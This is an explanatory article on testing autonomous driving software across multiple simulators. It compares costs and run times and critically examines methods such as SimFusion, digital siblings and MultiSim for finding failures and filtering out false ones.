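Running tests in a second simulator takes money, computing time and a lot of labour. To make it worthwhile, researchers have tried running most scenarios in a simple, fast simulator and only the doubtful ones in a detailed, slow one. They have also tried running scenarios in two simulators and trusting only the failures that occur in both.

### Licences, computers and labour

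If a team runs $n$ scenarios $k$ times each, and one run takes $t$ seconds, the total cost is roughly:

$$C = L + \frac{nkt}{3600}\,c + Hw$$

$L$ is the licence fee, $c$ the price of an hour of computing, $H$ the hours of labour and $w$ the hourly wage. If a team runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each, at 30 seconds per run, the runs take about 83 hours, or $83 if a suitable computer rents for $1 an hour. An engineer who earns $60 an hour and needs two weeks to set up the simulator costs $4,800. These prices are illustrative, but labour would remain the larger expense even if computing cost ten times as much, so the main drawback of slow runs is the time they take.

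Some simulators, such as CARLA, have free licences, but prices for the rest are hard to compare because researchers rarely report what they paid. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes general-purpose simulators such as PreScan as the affordable alternative to a *digital twin*, a simulator that replicates one specific vehicle. A digital twin can take up to five years to develop, so mostly large companies have one. The smaller firms that do much of the car makers' testing have to use general-purpose simulators.

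A good gaming PC is enough for many experiments. Ebadi and colleagues ran Apollo and SVL on one desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory and a GeForce RTX 2070 Super graphics card. Finding one computer that runs two simulators can be harder. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports that BeamNG needed Windows and at first ran very slowly despite a high-end graphics card. The simulator from the online-course company Udacity would not run on that Windows computer, so the team added a Linux laptop and tested this pair of simulators on two machines.

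### How long one test takes

Published run times range from a few seconds to several minutes. The driving systems in the table include Autoware Mini, a compact version of the open-source Autoware stack, and FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. CommonRoad is a two-dimensional simulator for testing motion planners.

| Driving system | Simulator | Time per test |
|---|---|---|
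| MetaDrive's bundled network | MetaDrive | about 4 s |
| Apollo, with exact object positions | SVL | about 10 s |
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | Its own simple simulator | 16 s |
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | CARLA | 30 s |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | CommonRoad | 80 s |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | BeamNG | 320 s |
| Pylot, random scenarios | CARLA | 336 s |

The scenarios and computers differed, so only rows for the same driving system are directly comparable. With Autoware Mini, the simple simulator was 1.8 times faster than CARLA, and with FrenetiX, CommonRoad was four times faster than BeamNG. However, FrenetiX took longer in simple CommonRoad than Autoware Mini did in detailed CARLA. A fast simulator saves little time if the driving system is slow or the scenario is long.

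A team can also save time within one simulator by running it at a lower frame rate. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) did this in MetaDrive, where computing time is proportional to the frame rate, so a run at 10 frames per simulated second takes a sixth as long as one at 60.

The researchers ran 1,000 random scenarios at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second and gave each run a score from 0 to 1 for progress, lane keeping and collisions. In 92.5 percent of the scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from each frame rate to the next. In some of these scenarios, the changes could add up to almost 0.15 between 10 and 60 frames per second. They found no visible feature, such as road shape, that distinguished the scenarios sensitive to frame rate from the rest.

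Their search method therefore predicts each scenario's score at every frame rate and picks the lowest rate whose score should be close to the score at 60 frames. Over the whole search, this was 16.8 percent more cost-effective than always using 60 frames. The advantage came in the first half of the search, but by the end both searches had found similarly dangerous scenarios. The method is therefore most useful to teams with little computing time. MetaDrive is a light simulator, though, and Osikowicz and colleagues estimate that the same experiment would take 160 days in a simulator that needs a minute per run.

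### Moving a test from one simulator to another

To run a test in a second simulator, engineers have to rebuild the scenario and connect the driving system. Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) write in *MultiDrive* that doing this by hand is costly and error-prone because simulators use different settings and interfaces.

One program automates the transfer of scenarios from CommonRoad to BeamNG. CommonRoad describes a lane as a polygon, while BeamNG needs a centre line and a width, so the program converts one into the other. It also adds the road surface and lane markings and puts each vehicle in its starting position. In all 80 scenarios checked, the starting positions and directions matched exactly, though the intersection had some visual faults.

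Drives that start the same way still differ between the two simulators. In CommonRoad, the car follows the planner's path exactly. In BeamNG, a controller steers a simulated car along that path, and the car strayed farther from it in sharper bends. Three different BeamNG cars deviated by similar amounts, so the road's shape mattered more than the choice of car, but in that comparison they drove at no more than about 5 m/s, too slowly to show much difference between vehicles.

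Connecting a complete driving system takes more work. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) needed a purpose-built interface to run Apollo with CarMaker, and it describes smooth integration of simulators and driving stacks as an open challenge. *Simulator Ensembles* argues that no existing driving stack works equally well with every simulator, since developers usually build a stack around one of them.

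Neural networks may also need retraining. *Simulator Ensembles* reports that TCP, a network other researchers had trained in CARLA, failed consistently in BeamNG and two other simulators. It had to be retrained on more than 62,000 images from all three, which made the comparison possible but meant that the study did not test the original network.

### Sending only doubtful scenarios to the slow simulator

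*SimFusion* sorts simulators by how much of the driving they model. *High-fidelity* simulators, such as CARLA and BeamNG, calculate sensor data and vehicle motion in detail. *Low-fidelity* simulators, such as CommonRoad and MetaDrive, usually give the driving system exact object positions, and they calculate the car's motion with simple equations like the bicycle model.

This division does not correspond to the labels "physics-based" and "game-engine". Kaufeld and colleagues count both CARLA and SVL as high-fidelity, although other researchers put them under different labels. Where a simulator falls also depends on how a team uses it. Ebadi and colleagues ran SVL with exact object positions, which brought it closer to a low-fidelity simulator.

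*SimFusion*'s developers paired CARLA with Autoware Mini's own simple simulator, and BeamNG with CommonRoad. They tested three situations, each with its own rule for a failure:

- a pedestrian crosses in front of Autoware Mini, which fails if it comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving
- a slower car cuts in front of Autoware Mini, which fails if the time to collision drops below 0.5 seconds
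- FrenetiX changes lanes on a motorway and fails if it comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or ends up more than 2 m from its goal

Before the search, the team ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair and recorded whether the verdicts agreed. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability $C(s)$ of agreement from the settings of a scenario $s$, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. During the search, the program chooses the simulator by a simple rule:

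$$\text{simulator for } s = \begin{cases}\text{fast} & \text{if } C(s) > 0.8\\ \text{slow} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The classifier only has to predict whether the slow simulator is likely to change the verdict, not how the driving system will behave. The search then uses the chosen simulator's result to create the next scenarios.

### Mostly agreement on passes

The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5 percent of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3 percent of the FrenetiX ones. Both showed a failure in only 1.7 percent, so the driving system passed in nearly all the scenarios where they agreed.

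Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. It can be calculated from precision and recall figures in a footnote to the paper, although the footnote seems to have swapped the two driving systems, since its figures fit the agreement rates only if they are switched back. Kappa is then about 0.04 for Autoware Mini and −0.13 for FrenetiX, so the fast simulator's verdict on a scenario was almost no help in predicting the slow simulator's verdict.

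It is also unclear whether the fast simulators mostly missed failures or raised false alarms. The team reports that they mostly missed failures, but the footnote's figures imply the reverse. With Autoware Mini, 16.5 percent of the scenarios failed only in the fast simulator and 5 percent only in CARLA. Kappa is the same whichever kind of error is more common, but missed failures are worse for a tester than false alarms.

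The classifier's F1 score was 0.87 for the pedestrian, 0.86 for the car cutting in and 0.75 for the lane change. These scores are weak evidence that the classifier is useful, because agreement is common and a rule that always predicted it would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. A better test is whether the classifier helps the search find failures.

### What the combination gained

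The team ran each search six times with a fixed time limit and confirmed all failures in the slow simulator. They also tried a *surrogate model*, which predicts the fitness value of a scenario and skips the simulation if the prediction is clear enough. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search:

| Method | Pedestrian (3 hours) | Cut-in (2.5 hours) | Lane change (6 hours) |
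|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Slow simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Slow simulator with surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Averaged over the three situations, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also used the slow simulator 31 percent less often than a search that used only that simulator.

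Speed does not explain most of the gain. With the pedestrian, SimFusion ran 410 scenarios per search against 360 in CARLA alone, but found more than three times as many failures. With the car cutting in, it ran slightly fewer scenarios than CARLA alone and still found more failures. The developers suggest that each simulator leads the search in a different direction, so a search that uses both explores more dangerous situations. If this is right, the fast simulator helps by leading the search to new situations, even when its results are unreliable.

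The developers also tested a version that chose between the two simulators at random instead of using the classifier. SimFusion found 17 percent more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX, so the classifier helps. The 22 percent difference implies that random choice found about 36 failures per FrenetiX search, more than twice as many as BeamNG alone. The developers attribute the gains to the classifier rather than to the use of two simulators, but their figures suggest that most of the gain came from using two.

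The paired runs for training are needed only once, and for Autoware Mini they took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, they raise the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method, including its own training. A team that ran only one pedestrian search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds in CARLA alone. The method therefore saves time only if the team runs at least two searches with the same driving system and type of scenario. These times exclude the final check of the failures in the slow simulator.

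SimFusion misses some failures. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator was rerun in the slow one, Autoware Mini failed 20 percent of the sampled pedestrian scenarios, and FrenetiX failed 16 percent of the sampled lane changes. In the pedestrian searches, about 169 scenarios per search ran only in the fast simulator, so at most about 34 failures went unnoticed, compared with the 247 that the search found. SimFusion is therefore good for finding many failures quickly, but a pass in the fast simulator is weak evidence of safety.

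All these figures use CARLA, the slow simulator, as the reference, but it was not run at its most accurate. The team advanced it in steps of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 2.25 m. CARLA's default physics substeps cover only 0.1 seconds of a step. Fidelity therefore depends on the settings as well as the simulator, and shorter steps might change the agreement rates. The team also tested only one pair of simulators for each driving system.

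### Using disagreement to remove false failures

A team can use a second simulator to check the first rather than to save time. The idea gained support after Borg and colleagues found that many failures in PreScan did not recur in Pro-SiVIC. A *false failure* is one caused by a fault or peculiarity of the simulator. Two simulators with different peculiarities will seldom produce the same false failure.

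Suppose a team tests 1,000 scenarios in two simulators, and the driving system would fail 50 of them in reality. Each simulator reveals 80 percent of the real failures and wrongly reports a failure in 5 percent of the other scenarios. One simulator alone then reports 40 real failures and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of its reported failures are real. If the simulators' errors are independent and the team counts only the failures that both report, it finds 32 real failures and two or three false ones, so about 93 percent are real. However, the team then misses 18 real failures instead of 10.

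In practice, simulators that share parts, such as a physics engine, produce more of the same false failures, and the filter lets those through.

### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues call two general-purpose simulators *digital siblings* when testers use them together in place of a digital twin. They paired BeamNG, which has soft-body physics, with the Udacity simulator, which uses the Unity game engine and PhysX rigid-body physics. The digital twin was the simulator of the 1:16-scale Donkey Car. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, at speeds up to 30 km/h.

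The team first searched for difficult roads in each sibling separately, which gave 10,260 tests. They sorted the roads into a *feature map*, a grid with the number of bends on one axis and the sharpest curvature on the other. Each cell gives the fraction of its roads on which the car left its lane. Testers can then see which kinds of road cause failures without mistaking many similar failures for different problems.

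The team then combined the two maps in two steps. In the first, they ran each sibling's roads in the other sibling too, so that both maps contained the same roads. If $n_1$ of the $N_1$ roads in a cell from the first search failed, and $n_2$ of the $N_2$ roads from the second, the cell's failure rate in that simulator is:

$$p = \frac{n_1+n_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

In the second step, they multiplied the failure rates that the two simulators gave for each cell:

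$$p_{\text{siblings}} = p_{\text{BeamNG}} \times p_{\text{Udacity}}$$

If the car fails on every road of a cell in Udacity but on none in BeamNG, the product of the two failure rates is 0, so the combined result shows no failure. This happened in one cell of roads with three bends, where the car did not fail in the twin either. In a cell of roads with one sharp bend, the car always failed in both simulators, so the product was 1, but only half the runs failed in the twin.

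The product is better for ranking roads than for estimating how often the car fails. If the failure rate is 50 percent in both siblings, the merged map shows 25 percent, even though the two agree. A third sibling with the same rate would lower it to 12.5 percent.

To test the method, the team ran all the roads in the twin and calculated the correlation between its map and each of the others. They did this once with ordinary simulated images and once with images that another neural network had altered to look like photographs from the real track:

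| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Siblings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The merged map matched the twin best in four of the six cases, but its lead over BeamNG was 0.01 or less in two of those. In the last case, it matched the twin less closely than either sibling did.

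The results were similar when the measure was how far the car strayed from the lane centre instead of the number of failures. By that measure, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin than the merged map did in all six cases, and Udacity alone correlated worse. A team that happened to choose BeamNG would have gained nothing from the second simulator. The siblings mainly protect a team that doesn't know which simulator is better, which is the usual situation.

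The twin is itself a simulator. Earlier research found that lane-keeping networks steered much the same way in it as in the real model car, but *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* later found that a simulated Donkey Car drove farther and turned more tightly than a real one given the same commands. The siblings' results therefore show how well they predict another simulator, and only indirectly how well they predict a real car.

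In this comparison, sharing a game engine did not make two simulators agree more closely. The Donkey Car simulator and Udacity both use Unity and rigid-body physics, yet BeamNG usually predicted the Donkey Car simulator's results better than Udacity did.

### MultiSim

The siblings method compares the simulators only after each search is over, so a search may spend hours on failures that exist in one simulator only. *MultiSim*, the method in *Simulator Ensembles*, runs each road in two simulators during the search. For two simulators, it gives every road $x$ four fitness values:

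$$F(x) = \big(f_1(x),\ f_2(x),\ f_d(x),\ f_a(x)\big)$$

The first two measure how far the car strays from the lane centre in each simulator. The search minimises their negatives, so a larger deviation counts as better. The third, $f_d$, is the difference between the first two, and the search keeps it small to favour roads on which the simulators agree. The fourth, $f_a$, is the distance to roads already found, and the search keeps it large to find varied roads.

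One road *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Suppose that on road A the car strays 2.6 m in BeamNG and 2.4 m in the Donkey Car simulator, and on road B it strays 3 m in BeamNG and 0.5 m in Donkey Car. Ignoring variety, neither road dominates the other, because B has the larger deviation in BeamNG while A has the smaller difference between simulators. A third road with deviations of 2.3 m and 2 m is worse than A on all three values, so the search is likely to drop it. At the end, MultiSim reports only roads on which the car strays more than 2.2 m in both simulators, which includes A but not B.

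The MultiSim team tested three lane-keeping networks with each pair of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car. They called a failure *simulator-agnostic*, or valid, if it also occurred in all five reruns in the simulators that the search had not used. On average, 70 percent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 percent for digital siblings and 47 percent for searches in one simulator.

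The comparison with a single simulator is biased towards MultiSim. A failure found by searching in one simulator had to occur again in two others, while a failure found by MultiSim had already occurred in two and only had to occur in a third. This explains part of the gap between 70 and 47 percent. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer because both methods used two simulators, but the difference there is only five percentage points.

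The share of valid failures also varies widely around the average, depending on the pair of simulators and the network tested. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 99 percent of failures were valid for Dave-2 and 98 percent for the ViT network, but only about 26 percent for TCP. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity had the highest rate, 80 percent. The researchers suspect that the best pair depends on whether a network is weaker at controlling the car or at interpreting images, but they did not test this. A team would therefore have to try several pairs before expecting the higher rates.

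Single-simulator searches found more failures in total, since each road needed only one run. For Dave-2, the search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, and pairs took longer than single simulators to find the first one. Validating over 6,000 failing tests afterwards took a little more than 25 hours, compared with about 1,400 hours for the searches. A team with little computing time could thus search in one simulator and rerun only the failures in others.

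MultiSim can also use a classifier to skip roads on which the simulators will probably disagree. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, this raised the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP, but only from 23.0 to 25.3 for Dave-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT. SimFusion's classifier instead sends doubtful scenarios to the more detailed simulator.

### Real faults that a filter throws away

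Filtering by agreement discards any real fault that only one simulator can reproduce. If a driving system steers badly after a tyre loses air, the fault may appear with BeamNG's soft-body tyres but will not appear in a rigid-body simulator that has no special rule for flat tyres. The filter would then discard BeamNG's correct result. Similarly, a system may brake for a ghost object only in a simulator with realistic radar echoes.

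In MultiSim's experiments, Dave-2 sometimes moved into the left lane in BeamNG when a short stretch of road led into a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in the Donkey Car simulator. The researchers could not tell whether this was a weakness of the network or an effect of how BeamNG draws the road. They found that many failures in Udacity probably occurred because its car could not steer as sharply as the others. Discarding those failures seems right when testing a car with normal steering, but it would be wrong for a vehicle that turns poorly.

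The classifier also predicted most disagreements on borderline roads, which the car neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. A filter therefore removes many of the scenarios that could show how close the system is to its limit.

Agreement between simulators does not prove that a failure is real, either. MultiSim assumes that a failure in all three simulators reveals a true defect. But Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator both use Unity and rigid-body physics, so the three simulators are not fully independent tests. All three networks also learned to drive from images of these same simulators, and nobody drove a real car on the roads where the networks failed.

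The researchers answer some of these objections. Biagiola and colleagues argue that time for tests on real tracks is limited, so testers should first look at failures that occur in both siblings. This is a good reason to prioritise these failures, but not to discard the others. The MultiSim team points out that testers usually cannot inspect or repair a simulator's code, so comparing results is often the only option. They also describe a version of their search that looks for disagreements, and suggest analysing the resulting roads to find the causes.

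*SimFusion* treats a missed failure as worse than a false one, so it uses the slower, more detailed simulator whenever the two are expected to disagree. This keeps failures that only the detailed simulator shows, but it assumes that the detailed simulator is right. The rule does not indicate which simulator to prefer when both are similarly detailed, as with CARLA and BeamNG.
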